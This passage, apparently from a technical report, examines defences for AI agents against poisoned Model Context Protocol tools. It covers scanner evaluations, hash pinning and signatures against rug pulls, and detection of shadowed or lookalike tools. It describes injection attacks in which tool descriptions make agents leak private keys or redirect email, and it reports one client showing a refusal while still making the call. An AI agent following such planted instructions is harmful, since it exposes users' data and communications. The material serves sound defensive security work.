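The arbiter prompt printed by Xing and colleagues contains the tool's name and arguments but not its description. The arbiter could therefore detect a poisoned calculator if the call included a private key as an extra argument. But if a poisoned description had made the agent send an email to the wrong address, the arbiter would receive only an ordinary email call. To check definitions at this stage, a team would have to add the description to the prompt.

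Xing and colleagues tested the system on 2,153 hostile and 3,105 harmless samples. The false positive rates in the following table are calculated from these counts and the published precision and recall:

| Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patterns alone | 97.7% | 38.9% | 0.6% | 1.8 ms |
| Classifier alone | 96.7% | 93.5% | 2.2% | 55.1 ms |
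| GPT-4o-mini alone | 92.1% | 97.0% | 5.8% | 788.4 ms |
| MCP-Guard with GPT-4o-mini | 91.5% | 99.5% | 6.4% | 505.9 ms |
| MCP-Scan with GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 85.7% | 0.2% | 613.2 ms |

The patterns missed most attacks but were rarely wrong when they matched. Their precision was much higher than the 22% in Cankurt's audit, partly because the rules were different and partly because 41% of the items in this test were attacks, while Cankurt's servers may have contained none.

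The full system missed only one attack in 200, compared with about one in 15 for the classifier alone, but it flagged almost three times as many harmless items and took nine times as long. At these rates, if only 2% of items were hostile, 24% of the items the full system flagged would be real attacks, compared with 46% for the classifier. Catching more attacks may justify the extra false alarms and time in a scan that runs once before a company installs a tool, where a missed attack could do serious harm and a person can review the alerts. Blocking 6% of harmless calls would be much harder to accept in a system that people use all day.

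The choice of arbiter also matters. Xing and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The classifier scored 95.1% without an arbiter. Of the eight language models tested as arbiter, only GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B raised that score, and Llama 2 13B lowered it to 76.2%. The full system averaged 89.1% across the eight, a large improvement on the 65.7% average for the same models alone, as Xing and colleagues point out.

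Some of these results do not fit the published design. The patterns and the classifier take about 57 milliseconds, so the other 449 milliseconds of MCP-Guard's average time must come mostly from the arbiter. If GPT-4o-mini took its usual 788 milliseconds per item, more than half the samples must have reached it, although Xing and colleagues state that over 90% of traffic needs little processing. With Llama 2 13B, the system flagged about 42% of harmless samples. An arbiter that could only release borderline items could not have caused these false alarms. The tested version probably sent far more items to the arbiter than the design describes, so a team that built MCP-Guard from the description might get different results.

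The test results are also weak evidence of how well MCP-Guard finds poisoned definitions in particular. Xing and colleagues drew their test set from a collection of 70,448 samples, some of which were produced with help from GPT-4. Almost 97% of the collection consists of jailbreak instructions, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules. Only 40 samples belong to the category for the emphatic tags that attackers have used in poisoned descriptions. The test set may have a different mix.

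Xing and colleagues also report 100% precision on two outside test sets, AgentDefense and MCPSecBench, but neither set contained harmless samples that MCP-Guard could have flagged by mistake. On both sets, accuracy exactly equals recall, which is below 100%. With perfect precision, this is possible only if every sample was an attack. The recall figures are more useful. With Llama 3 8B as arbiter, MCP-Guard found 93.1% of the attacks in AgentDefense and 90.0% in MCPSecBench.

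MCP-Guard reads the contents of calls, which may include private files and database queries. Xing and colleagues recommend running it on the user's own infrastructure and deleting the contents after each check. A scan that reads only tool definitions exposes much less private data.

### Giving the result to a person

A reviewer needs the exact text that caused the alert, with any invisible characters made visible, and the field it came from. The alert should also include the method that flagged the text. If a classifier flagged it, the scanner can score each sentence separately to help the reviewer find the suspicious one.

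The reviewer can then ask whether the tool needs the instruction to do its job. context7's first tool finds an identifier that its second tool uses, so an instruction to call them in that order makes sense, but a calculator doesn't need a private key. Harder cases often involve a plausible excuse, such as the claim that the Python formatter needed the conversation to format code correctly. The reviewer may have to read the code or run the tool to find out whether it uses the data it requests.

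Reviewing alerts is the slowest step. If each alert takes five minutes, Cankurt's 27 alerts would take more than two hours to review, most of it spent on harmless tools. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without reading them, much as users accept tool calls without looking.

A second reviewer would help with doubtful cases and show how consistent the judgements are. Xing and colleagues had people check some of their samples and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They report a high value, above 0.8, and discarded about 15% of the samples as poor. However, their reviewers were checking whether artificial attacks had kept their intended meaning. People could more easily disagree about whether a real database tool is too dangerous to install.

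The reviewer's decision should be stored with the full definition, because it applies only to the text that the reviewer read.

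## Detecting tool definitions that change after approval

MCP does not require a new approval when a tool's definition changes. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the protocol ties the user's consent to a tool's name, so a server can keep the name and replace everything else. *MCP-38* reported in March 2026 that clients did not alert users when a definition changed. A server's operator could therefore make a harmful change after approval, known as a rug pull, without anyone noticing.

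The usual defence is pinning, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and comparing later versions with it. Package managers do this for the libraries a program depends on.

### How pinning works

Pinning takes six steps:

1. Select the fields to protect. These should include the name, title, description and whole input schema, along with anything else that the client passes to the model or uses to decide whether to ask for approval.
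2. Write the fields in a fixed order and format, for example with the keys in alphabetical order at every level and no optional spaces.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the result. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.
4. When the user approves the tool, store the hash with the full definition and the server's identity.
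5. Each time the server lists its tools, repeat the first three steps and compare the new hash with the stored one.
6. If they differ, keep the tool away from the model, show the user what has changed and ask for approval again.

The last step has to happen before the model receives the new definition, because a tool's description can influence the model even if the tool is never called.

The scanner can detect changes only in the fields it hashes. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has a function that hashes a tool's description, input schema and title, according to the source code on Socket. The *MCP* documentation for ai-tool-guard, a smaller library, describes a fingerprint made from only the tool's name and schema, which would stay the same if an attacker added an instruction to the tool's main description. *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project by jkelly-dev1,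 found that pinning only what the approval window displayed caught one of eight changes. The project is too small to show how common this problem is, but it illustrates why the hash should cover more than the text the user sees.

The timing of the comparison depends on when the client fetches the tool list. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the client fetches a new list after five minutes, a period set by the server, or immediately if the server notifies it of a change. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that clients must opt in to these notifications. A malicious server can also withhold them, so a client should check every list it fetches.

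The stored records need protection too. *MCP Tool Description Drift*, an article by the security vendor ArkForge, warns against keeping them in an ordinary file on the agent's machine. An attacker who could write to that file could replace the old hash with the hash of a poisoned definition. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes an alternative in which development teams can keep the hashes in a lockfile with their source code. The team can then review a changed definition as a diff, like any other code change.

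A scanner should also keep its record of a server that disappears. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 88.6 days and recorded 778 cases in which a server disappeared and returned. In 12 of them, the server returned with a different description. A scanner that had deleted its records would have treated these servers as new and had no earlier descriptions to compare.

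### Three changes to one definition

Suppose that a user approves the following weather tool, whose description contains a spelling mistake. The server happens to send it in exactly the fixed format:

```json
{"description":"Report the curent weather in one place","inputSchema":{"properties":{"location":{"description":"A town or postcode","type":"string"}},"required":["location"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_weather"}
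```

Later, the server sends one of three new versions, each with a single change from the approved one. The first puts the name before the description. The second corrects "curent" to "current". The third adds a sentence to the description instructing the model to read a private file before every call.

| Version | Hash of the text as sent | Alarm? | Hash of the fixed format | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
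| Approved | H1 | | H1 | |
| Keys reordered | H2 | Yes | H1 | No |
| Spelling corrected | H3 | Yes | H3 | Yes |
| Instruction added | H4 | Yes | H4 | Yes |

The fixed format prevents the false alarm about the reordered keys, which make no difference to the tool. But even with this format, comparing H3 and H4 with H1 doesn't show how much the other two versions changed, because changing a single letter produces a completely different hash. The scanner therefore needs the full approved definition as well as its hash. By comparing the approved and new texts, it can show the user that the second version has one extra letter and the third has a new sentence. It can also check the new text for hidden instructions before it asks the user.

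Descriptions must be formatted in exactly the same way before each hash is computed. Bharti found 781 stored hashes that did not seem to match the registry's current descriptions. In 34 of these cases, the description had not changed. The program that stored the hashes had removed spaces from the ends of each description, but the program that checked them had not.

The format can also remove too much. If a scanner deletes invisible characters before hashing, an attacker can use them to add an instruction without triggering an alarm. Deleting these characters helps with pattern rules, but the hash should cover everything the model can read.

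### Trust on first use

Pinning treats the first approved definition as the standard for all later ones, an approach known as trust on first use. If that definition was already poisoned, the scanner stores it as good. The scanner will then raise no alarm while the hostile text remains, but will raise one if somebody removes the text.

The problem is likely to arise when an organisation adds pinning to tools it already uses. Pinning all the current definitions automatically on the first day in effect approves them without review. A comment in Vercel's code on Socket recommends taking the first fingerprint when a person has reviewed the tool. The check for hidden instructions should therefore come before the scanner stores a hash.

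Pinning still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to poison the definition before the user first approves it. Pinning also requires no cooperation from the server's operator or the registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) therefore recommends that clients pin server addresses and packages this way until the registry offers something better.

*MCP-38* describes gradual drift, in which an attacker makes a series of changes that each look harmless but together turn a safe tool into a dangerous one. If each approval replaces the stored definition, the user sees only the latest change. A scanner that also keeps the first reviewed version can show how much the definition has changed since someone read all of it.

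### How often servers change

The number of alarms pinning causes depends mostly on how often honest developers change their tools. The best figures come from the official registry, but it covers only part of what a scanner needs to compare.

In August 2026 Kraishan collected every server in the registry, 21,643 in all, with 72,606 version records. Of these servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. The census compared each version with the next:

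| Change at any point in the server's history | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Description, packages or endpoint | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if a server's identifiers stay the same while its description or endpoint (the web address to which a client sends its calls) changes. Any rewritten description counts, even if the only edit is a harmless spelling correction. About nine in ten servers with a silent change had their description rewritten at least once.

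None of these figures measures changes to tool definitions. The registry's format has no field for tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 records contains them. The descriptions in the census cover whole servers, and the registry limits them to 100 characters, as Bharti notes. An operator could poison every tool on a server without changing the server's registry entry.

The endpoint moves are the closest thing in the registry to a rug pull, since the server's name stays the same while calls go to a different host. Kraishan does not claim that any of the 370 were malicious and considers most "surely routine migrations". A company might have changed its hosting provider, for example, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The danger is greatest for clients that look up the address again, because a client with the old address in its configuration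 would continue to call the old host.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was 0 days, and three-quarters had changed within 6.5 days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. This conclusion seems too strong, because the study appears to measure time from the server's first publication, not from when a user installed it. Developers often correct mistakes on the day of a release, and someone who installs the server a month later would never see the earlier version.

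Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding in their source code (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). If 10% of the other servers had a serious finding, this ratio would mean that about 25% of those with silent changes did. Kraishan suggests that careless development may lead to both. The comparison does not adjust for a server's age or the size of its code, which were also linked to serious findings, and some of the findings were false alarms. A silent change is therefore a reason to look at a server more closely, but weak evidence that the change itself did harm.

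The 51.1% figure can also overstate how often a typical server changes, because it excludes servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21% of the whole registry. Bharti found a similar pattern for April to July 2026. Of 18,748 servers observed at least ten times, 75.2% never changed any part of their entry, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, only 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed. New servers changed more often than older ones, which fits the short time to first change in the census.

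Tool definitions may change more often than registry entries. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which followed servers through successive releases, reports that 32.5% of the original tools had been modified by the latest version and 22.1% had been deprecated. An organisation that pins its tools can expect some of them to trigger an alarm eventually.

As with the pattern rules in Cankurt's audit, most of these alarms will probably concern harmless text. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a routine update in which the developer rewords three descriptions and triggers three alarms. The article recommends separating changes that coincide with a new version from other changes, without suppressing their alarms. This would help a team sort the alarms, but a change that comes with a new version can still be malicious, because an attacker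 who takes over a developer's account can publish a poisoned definition as an ordinary update.

### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding digital signatures to MCP to show who did. In this design, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the tool's provider uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to sign the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and list of permissions. Clients check the signature with a public key that the provider gives them. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature.

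The client performs the check before it shows the tool to the user or the model:

1. If the signature does not match the definition, the client rejects the tool.
2. If the tool is new to the client, or has a newer version number than the approved one, the client asks the user to approve it.
3. If the version number is the same but the hash of the definition is different, the client records possible tampering and asks the user again.
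4. If the version is older than the approved one, the client records a warning and follows its own policy.
5. Once the tool is accepted, the client stores its version, hash and permissions.

The policy for older versions matters because their signatures remain valid, so an attacker could bring back a signed version with a known weakness. In Bhatt and colleagues' simplified code, a client without such a policy would log a warning and then store the older version as approved.

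Someone who broke into a web host could not alter a signed definition unnoticed without the provider's private key. Signatures would also stop a stranger from passing off a copied tool as the provider's own. Bhatt and colleagues call this impersonation "tool poisoning", although the term usually refers to hidden instructions. ETDI does not detect those, since a provider can sign them too.

Signatures also don't stop a provider that turns hostile, or someone who steals its private key, from signing a harmful new version. The protection here comes from asking the user to approve the tool again, which ordinary pinning also does. ETDI adds evidence of who published the definition, even the first time a client encounters it. This makes it harder to poison a tool before first use, provided the client has the right public key.

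Bhatt and colleagues suggest distributing public keys with the AI application or through a trusted registry. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry that would also hold the signed definitions and a log of changes. A second version of ETDI uses OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited access to a service. A separate identity provider issues a token for one version of a tool and can withdraw the token if the tool is compromised.

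There is little sign that ETDI has been widely adopted. Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code, and PyPI hosts *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, a package meant to work with existing servers. Signatures protect a user only if both the provider and the client support them, and Bhatt and colleagues list adoption as a challenge, along with key management.

The official MCP registry verifies who published a server through a GitHub account or ownership of a web domain, but as of August 2026 it did not require signed code or review what servers do, according to Real Python (2026). In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), Metere proposed another scheme for verifying servers before use, with a companion proposal to change MCP itself. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP's security group still lists tool identity and changes in behaviour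 among its open problems.

### Changed code behind an unchanged definition

Some rug pulls change only the code. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a wallpaper tool starts uploading the user's financial documents weeks after approval, while its version number stays at 1.0.

If the definition also stays the same, neither pinning nor ETDI's basic check would detect the change, because the hash and the signature depend only on the definition's text.

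To cover some of these cases, ETDI's signed definition can include a hash of the API contract, which formally describes the requests and responses of the service behind the tool. A change to the contract then requires a new version and a new approval. However, the wallpaper tool could upload documents without any change to its contract. A dishonest provider could also change the contract and leave the old hash in place, because the provider supplies the hash.

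For a local server, the user can pin the code as well as the definition. Before each start, the software that launches the server hashes the package file and starts the server only if the hash matches the approved one. For each file in a release of MCP's own Python package, PyPI (2026) publishes the SHA-256 hash and a signed record of the publisher.

A fixed version number alone gives less protection. Chen and colleagues recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 real servers and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses although their version numbers had not changed. Three were weather tools with updated content, and one recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three changed after a reinstallation. Their servers allowed a range of versions of a library they depended on, and the reinstallation brought in a newer version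 that worded its error messages differently. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice, but a hostile version of the library could have arrived in the same way.

The package's hash would not have revealed this, because the library was in a separate package. To cover the library, the user must also pin every dependency, or pin a container image that includes the server and its libraries. The pin should use the image's digest, a hash of its contents, because the image's name can later point to a different image.

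| What the user pins | Changes it detects | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | Text that the model reads | Server code |
| Endpoint host | A move to another host | Anything that changes on the same host |
| Package file | Code in that package | Separate libraries; outside services |
| Container image | Code and libraries in the image | Code downloaded later; outside services |

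A matching image shows only that the user is running the same image as before. The code could still be unsafe, since trust on first use applies to code as well. Definitions also need their own pin, because a program can fetch its descriptions from elsewhere when it starts.

With a remote server, the user can still pin the tool definitions but cannot hold the code at a fixed version. Even pinning the definitions may take extra work. Zuplo's gateway, which passes traffic between agents and servers, did not yet do this automatically in June 2026, as Totten acknowledged in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You* (2026), an article for the company.

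One remaining way to notice changed code is to test whether the tool still behaves as before. ProbeID, the system built by Chen and colleagues, makes up to 512 test calls when the user approves a tool and stores the responses. Later, it repeats a secret random selection of the calls. It scores the difference between each pair of responses from 0 (no difference) to 1 (completely different), ignoring details such as timestamps. ProbeID rejects the tool if the average difference exceeds the tool's normal variation by more than

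ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2*m*)),

where *m* is the number of calls and δ is the accepted risk of error. With δ at 5%, the margin ε is 0.06 for 512 calls but 0.51 for seven. A normally consistent tool with only seven test calls could therefore give three completely different responses and still pass.

Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some tools with versions that returned altered values. ProbeID reduced the number of tasks in which the agent received wrong values from 15 to nine. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour. The benchmark counted every task as a success with or without ProbeID, so a company that monitored only whether tasks were completed would not have noticed the problem.

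Fully testing a tool this way can take minutes on a slow server, and calls that write or delete data are safe only in a sandbox. ProbeID may also reject a legitimate update that changes a tool's responses. Someone then has to approve the tool and record its responses again. ProbeID would still miss a tool like the one in CrowdStrike's example, which copies data to an attacker while returning the same responses.

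## Finding shadowed tools

A scanner has to compare all the servers that an agent uses together to find shadowed tools, whereas it can check for hidden instructions or later changes one server at a time. It can find copied tool names by matching them across servers, but it has to check each definition for text about the others to find one that redirects another server's tool.

### Which tool runs when two share a name

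Suppose a company's email server and a stranger's server both offer a tool called `send_email`. The model picks a tool by name, and the client has to send the call to one of the two servers. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients tell such tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name, but does not require it.

Several clients add a prefix to every tool's name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds `mcp__` and the server's name, according to an issue on Drupal's website. The code editor Zed used to fail when two servers had a tool with the same name. It now adds the server's name too but still shows users the original name, according to *agent*, Fenner's note accompanying the change. Unless Zed shows the server elsewhere, a user could approve a call without knowing which server will receive it. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI*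 (2026) reports that OpenAI merged a similar change into Codex CLI in April 2026.

Toolkits for building agents often leave the choice to the developer. Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) describes the toolkit's prefix for tool names as optional. The OpenAI Agents SDK stops with an error when two tools share a name, according to Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*. This is safe but inconvenient if both servers are legitimate.

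Spring AI, a Java toolkit, renames only duplicate tools. It adds a numbered prefix, so a second `send_email` becomes `alt_1_send_email` (Spring, *Class DefaultMcpToolNamePrefixGenerator*). The server that registers first keeps the plain name. If that were the stranger's server, the company's own tool would get the prefixed name, which looks like a backup. Developers can replace this scheme with their own through the interface described in Tzolov's *Interface McpToolNamePrefixGenerator*.

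A prefix helps only if the client also uses it to decide which server receives the call. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested this in Cursor with two servers that each had a `send_email` tool and returned different confirmations. Cursor added a prefix to both names, but when the model chose the second server's tool, Cursor ran the first server's. It ignored the prefixes and always ran the first match in the list, which followed the order of the configuration file. Li and Gao reported this to Cursor, which classified it as a functional issue and may have changed the behavior since.

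The same kind of mistake happened to a Cursor user without any attacker. *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes how the servers for GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian both offered a tool named `get_file_contents`. Cursor sent a request for a note to GitHub's tool, which rejected it because it didn't name a repository owner. If both tools had accepted the same arguments, the user might not have seen an error.

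A client could also keep the last tool loaded, for example if it stores tools in a table indexed by name and each new entry overwrites the old one. In either case, an attacker benefits from controlling the loading order. PolicyLayer's *What is Tool Shadowing?* warns that a malicious server could adjust its response time to do this. PolicyLayer, which sells a product that checks tool calls, also describes a copied tool that forwards each request to the genuine server and records the arguments. The user would get correct results while the attacker collected passwords and database queries.

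If two tools' names differ slightly, the client has no clash to resolve, so the model chooses between them. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, gave a malicious tool almost the same name as a harmless one. Claude Desktop, Cursor and an OpenAI model each chose the malicious tool in all 15 attempts. With either of two published defences, Claude Desktop and Cursor still chose it every time, while the OpenAI model's rate fell to 40% with one defence and 66.7% with the other.

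Yang and colleagues conclude that the systems match names instead of checking where a tool comes from, which does not explain why the malicious tool was always chosen. They also describe Cursor's choice between similar names as apparently random, but a random choice between two tools has only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of picking the malicious one 15 times in a row. The order of the tools or the wording of their descriptions may have decided the result, so the test does not show that a similar name is enough by itself to get a malicious tool chosen.

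### Comparing the names

A check for copied names takes five steps:

1. Attach the server's identity to each tool. This should come from the user's configuration and include the package or web address. A server also reports a name for itself, but Model Context Protocol warns that two servers may report the same one.
2. Group tools whose original names are identical. These are the names that a client could send to the wrong server.
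3. Normalise the names by changing capitals to small letters and removing underscores, hyphens and dots. Group the tools that now match.
4. Compare the remaining names by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one name into the other.
5. Compare the descriptions, for example by turning each into an embedding and measuring how close the embeddings are.

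Normalising names matters because the protocol treats them as case-sensitive and allows both underscores and hyphens. If three servers offer `send_email`, `send-email` and `sendEmail` respectively, a client treats these as different names and a check for identical names finds no match, even though all three describe the same action to a model.

The following table compares six names from six different servers:

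| Original name | Normalised name | Edit distance from `sendemail` |
|---|---|---:|
| `send_email` | `sendemail` | 0 |
| `send-email` | `sendemail` | 0 |
| `sendEmail` | `sendemail` | 0 |
| `send_mail` | `sendmail` | 1 |
| `read_email` | `reademail` | 2 |
| `email_send` | `emailsend` | 8 |

A limit of one edit from `send_email` would catch `send_mail`, which probably does the same job. A limit of two would also flag `read_email`, which does something quite different. Neither would catch `email_send`, although it has the same two words. The scanner can catch it by splitting each name into words and sorting them before the comparison. It should split the names before it removes capitals and underscores, since these show where the words begin.

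No comparison of names would link `send_email` to a tool called `deliver_message`, but their descriptions might be almost the same, so the last step could find them. That step also helps to sort the exact name matches. Two tools called `search` are less likely to replace each other if one searches a shop and the other searches legal documents.

Near matching takes more computation and raises more false alarms as the number of tools grows, because the scanner compares every pair. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 tools make 19,900. If the scanner wrongly matches 0.1% of pairs, it raises about 20 false alarms with 200 tools and about 500 with 1,000.

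The scanner can leave out pairs from the same server, but this removes few of them. If the 200 tools came from 20 servers with ten tools each, 19,000 pairs would remain. It helps more to check only pairs that include a tool an attacker would most want to copy, such as one that sends messages, makes payments or handles passwords. If 20 of the 200 tools are sensitive, only 3,790 pairs include at least one of them, and the expected number of false alarms falls to about four. However, the scanner then no longer looks for copies of the other 180 tools.

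### Good reasons to share a name

A scanner that treats every shared name as an attack would raise false alarms, because two servers can have a good reason to use the same name. Stacklok's *Tool aggregation and conflict resolution* gives the example of GitHub and the project management program Jira, which both have a tool called `create_issue`. Both tools create issues, so the name is the obvious choice for each. A user might also connect the same email server twice, once for work and once for a private account, and every tool name would then appear twice.

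Microsoft surveyed 1,470 servers from two catalogues, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub, and found that 775 of their roughly 12,600 tools, or about 6%, shared a name with another tool. The researchers started each server and recorded its tools. They removed servers with identical features so that copies would not inflate the count. The most common shared name was `search`, which 32 servers used. `get_user` and `execute_query` each appeared 11 times, and `list_tables` ten times.

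These are ordinary names for common tasks, and most of the clashes are probably accidental, although the survey did not check for malice. It also counted clashes across whole catalogues, so someone who uses five servers would see far fewer, but a company gateway that combines hundreds could have many.

Microsoft also lists 23 tool names related to web search, including `websearch`, `web_search`, `search_web` and `search-web`. Normalising reduces these four to `websearch` and `searchweb`, which are six edits apart. Sorting the words would group the last three but not `websearch`, because nothing marks where its second word begins. But `websearch` matches `web_search` after normalising, so a scanner that combined the two checks would link all four. This would help someone who wants to avoid confusion, but it would be a false alarm if the scanner reported the group as an attack.

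Accidental clashes can still do harm. Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools or agents that are reasonable on their own make a system less effective together. The agent may take more steps, use more text, recover badly from errors or fail at the task. Clashing names are only one cause. In one of Microsoft's examples, a team of agents can work with GitHub through a web browser, the command line or an MCP server. If one agent switches to a different branch (a separate version of the code) in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and the agents may then have conflicting information about which version they are editing.

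A scanner should therefore report a shared name as an ambiguity and use other evidence to decide how urgent it is. Tools from two well-known publishers need only a prefix to tell them apart, but if a new tool from an unknown publisher has the same name as a bank's payment tool and a nearly identical description, a person should review it before the agent runs. MCP-Scan found two shared tool names on the 33 servers in Cankurt's audit, but Cankurt reports no evidence that either was an attack.

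### Lookalike packages and abandoned accounts

An attacker can also imitate a whole server by giving a package a name similar to that of a trusted package. PolicyLayer calls this "tool squatting" to distinguish it from copying a tool's name. When Yang and colleagues gave a malicious server a name that imitated a trusted server's, the attack succeeded in every attempt on all three systems.

mcp-audit looks for such packages by measuring the edit distance between each package's name and the names in a registry. In Cankurt's audit, it raised one alert of this kind, and the alert was wrong. The package was `mcp-server-time`, one of MCP's official example servers.

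Cankurt does not explain what caused the match, but server names are hard to compare because so many share the same words. The first 11 of the 15 characters in `mcp-server-time` are the common prefix `mcp-server-`, so an invented package called `mcp-server-tide` would match it in 14 of 15 characters, or 93%. Without the prefix, `time` and `tide` match in three of four, or 75%. A scanner should remove the common parts before it measures the distance between names, and allow fewer edits in short names. It should also recognise the exact names of official packages, so that it doesn't report the original as a copy.

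Removing the common parts creates another problem, because many packages differ only in those parts. Li and Gao studied 67,057 entries collected from six catalogues in June and July 2025. Among the MCP servers on npm, they found 408 groups of packages with the same base name but different additions, such as `-mcp` and `-mcp-server`. Different people maintained the packages in 80.6% of the groups.

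Each group has at least two packages, so the groups contain at least 816. Li and Gao found fewer than 8,000 MCP servers on npm, which means at least a tenth of them belong to such a group. An attacker could easily hide a malicious package among them. However, developers who write servers for the same popular service will naturally choose similar names. Li and Gao did not report that any of these packages was malicious, so the figure doesn't measure how often attackers imitate other packages.

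Even an exact name and address may not lead to the original owner. Most catalogue entries link to code on GitHub, which lets someone else register a deleted account's name after 90 days. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links in four catalogues, and 212 of them pointed to account names that anyone could register. An attacker could register one of these names and recreate the server there, so that the existing catalogue entry links to the attacker's code.

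Renamed accounts carry a similar risk. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but only until someone registers the old name and creates a project with the same title. Li and Gao found 304 entries that an attacker could take over this way. In 139 cases, the catalogue also listed a server of the same name under the owner's new account, so a user could choose the vulnerable entry by mistake.

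The two groups total 516 entries, about 1% of the 52,539 in these four catalogues. Some servers appear in more than one catalogue, so the number of separate servers may be lower. Li and Gao did not take over any accounts or report that anyone else had.

Attackers can also take control of a server whose owner still maintains it. Some developers had published their own GitHub access tokens in configuration examples on the catalogue mcp.so. Li and Gao found nine tokens in 5,659 examples, and five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. Someone with a working token could change the definitions in the owner's code. When Li and Gao repeated the search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

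Comparing names would not reveal any of these takeovers, because the name stays the same. Li and Gao's scanner, MCPInspect, instead requests the link and checks whether the GitHub account still exists. A scanner could also look for redirects and for accounts newer than the server's entry in the catalogue. If the user has already pinned the package file, checking against the pin would also catch a replacement with different code.

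### Instructions about another server's tools

In the other form of tool shadowing, a tool's description changes how the agent uses a different tool, without copying its name. In Invariant Labs' experiment, the description of a tool for adding numbers changed where a trusted tool sent email. Li and Gao tried a similar attack on four applications, with up to three models per application and five attempts for each combination of the two. It worked in most settings in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, but in some cases it displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. By default, every application except Cline showed only a short summary, so the user would see that the email had been sent but not who received it.

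Yang and colleagues found lower rates. Their attack succeeded in three of 15 attempts on Claude Desktop, eight on OpenAI and one on Cursor. Their test used different models and also a different method, in which the user's request led the model to call a genuine checking tool and then a malicious one that altered the first tool's result. They attribute Cursor's low rate to a limit on calling several tools in a row, not to better detection. This limit would not stop the email attack, which needs only one call to the genuine tool.

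The scanner can look for these instructions as follows:

1. List the names of all the tools and servers that the agent can use, including the application's built-in tools.
2. Search every definition for names from outside its own server. Include the normalised forms, and general phrases such as "the email tool".
3. Separate simple mentions from rules about when to call the other tool, which arguments to give it or what to do with its results.
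4. Show the reviewer both definitions and the sentence that connects them.

Common words cause false matches in the second step. If one server has a tool called `search`, the scanner will find that word in many harmless descriptions. The scanner can ignore the word unless it appears next to an instruction or is formatted as a tool name, such as in quotation marks. An attacker can also write a rule that names no tool, such as one about "all outgoing messages". Finding such a rule requires checking what the text means, for example with a language model that receives the whole tool surface.

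Legitimate tools refer to each other too, usually to help the model choose between them. Archestra's *MCP Tool Naming Conventions for Reliable Agent Tool Selection* recommends descriptions that point the model to a related tool when that one would suit the task better. Tools that work in sequence also need instructions about their order. Cisco's pattern rules mistakenly flagged context7's instructions of this kind.

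It therefore helps to know which server the other tool belongs to, and whether the rule applies only while the model is using the tool that contains it. A weather tool might have any of these invented references in its description:

| Reference | Other tool's server | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Find the place's identifier with `find_place` first | Same | Normal |
| Use a tide tool for questions about the sea | Another | Probably harmless |
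| Save every forecast with the file tool | Another | Review, because the user may not want this |
| A rule that changes who receives the user's emails | Another | Block |

The email rule has nothing to do with weather and applies even when nobody asks for a forecast. It also replaces something the user chose. Either trait is a stronger sign of an attack than the mere mention of another tool.

A harmless reference to another tool can become dangerous if two tools share a name. Li and Gao found five servers whose descriptions direct the model to other tools without allowing for such clashes. For example, one server's email-listing tool has an instruction, marked as important, to call `mark_email_as_handled` afterwards. If another server offered a tool with that name, a client that runs the first match could call the wrong one. The scanner should therefore recheck references whenever the user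 adds a server, even if no existing definition has changed.

### Preventing shadowing

**Prefixes** are the easiest fix for tools that share a name. Microsoft recommends that MCP itself provide formal namespaces, which would separate tools by server in every client. Until it does, the client should take each server's prefix from the user's own configuration. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Session groups*, part of the official Python toolkit's documentation, instead uses the name the server reports for itself, so a malicious server could get a trusted server's prefix by reporting the same name.

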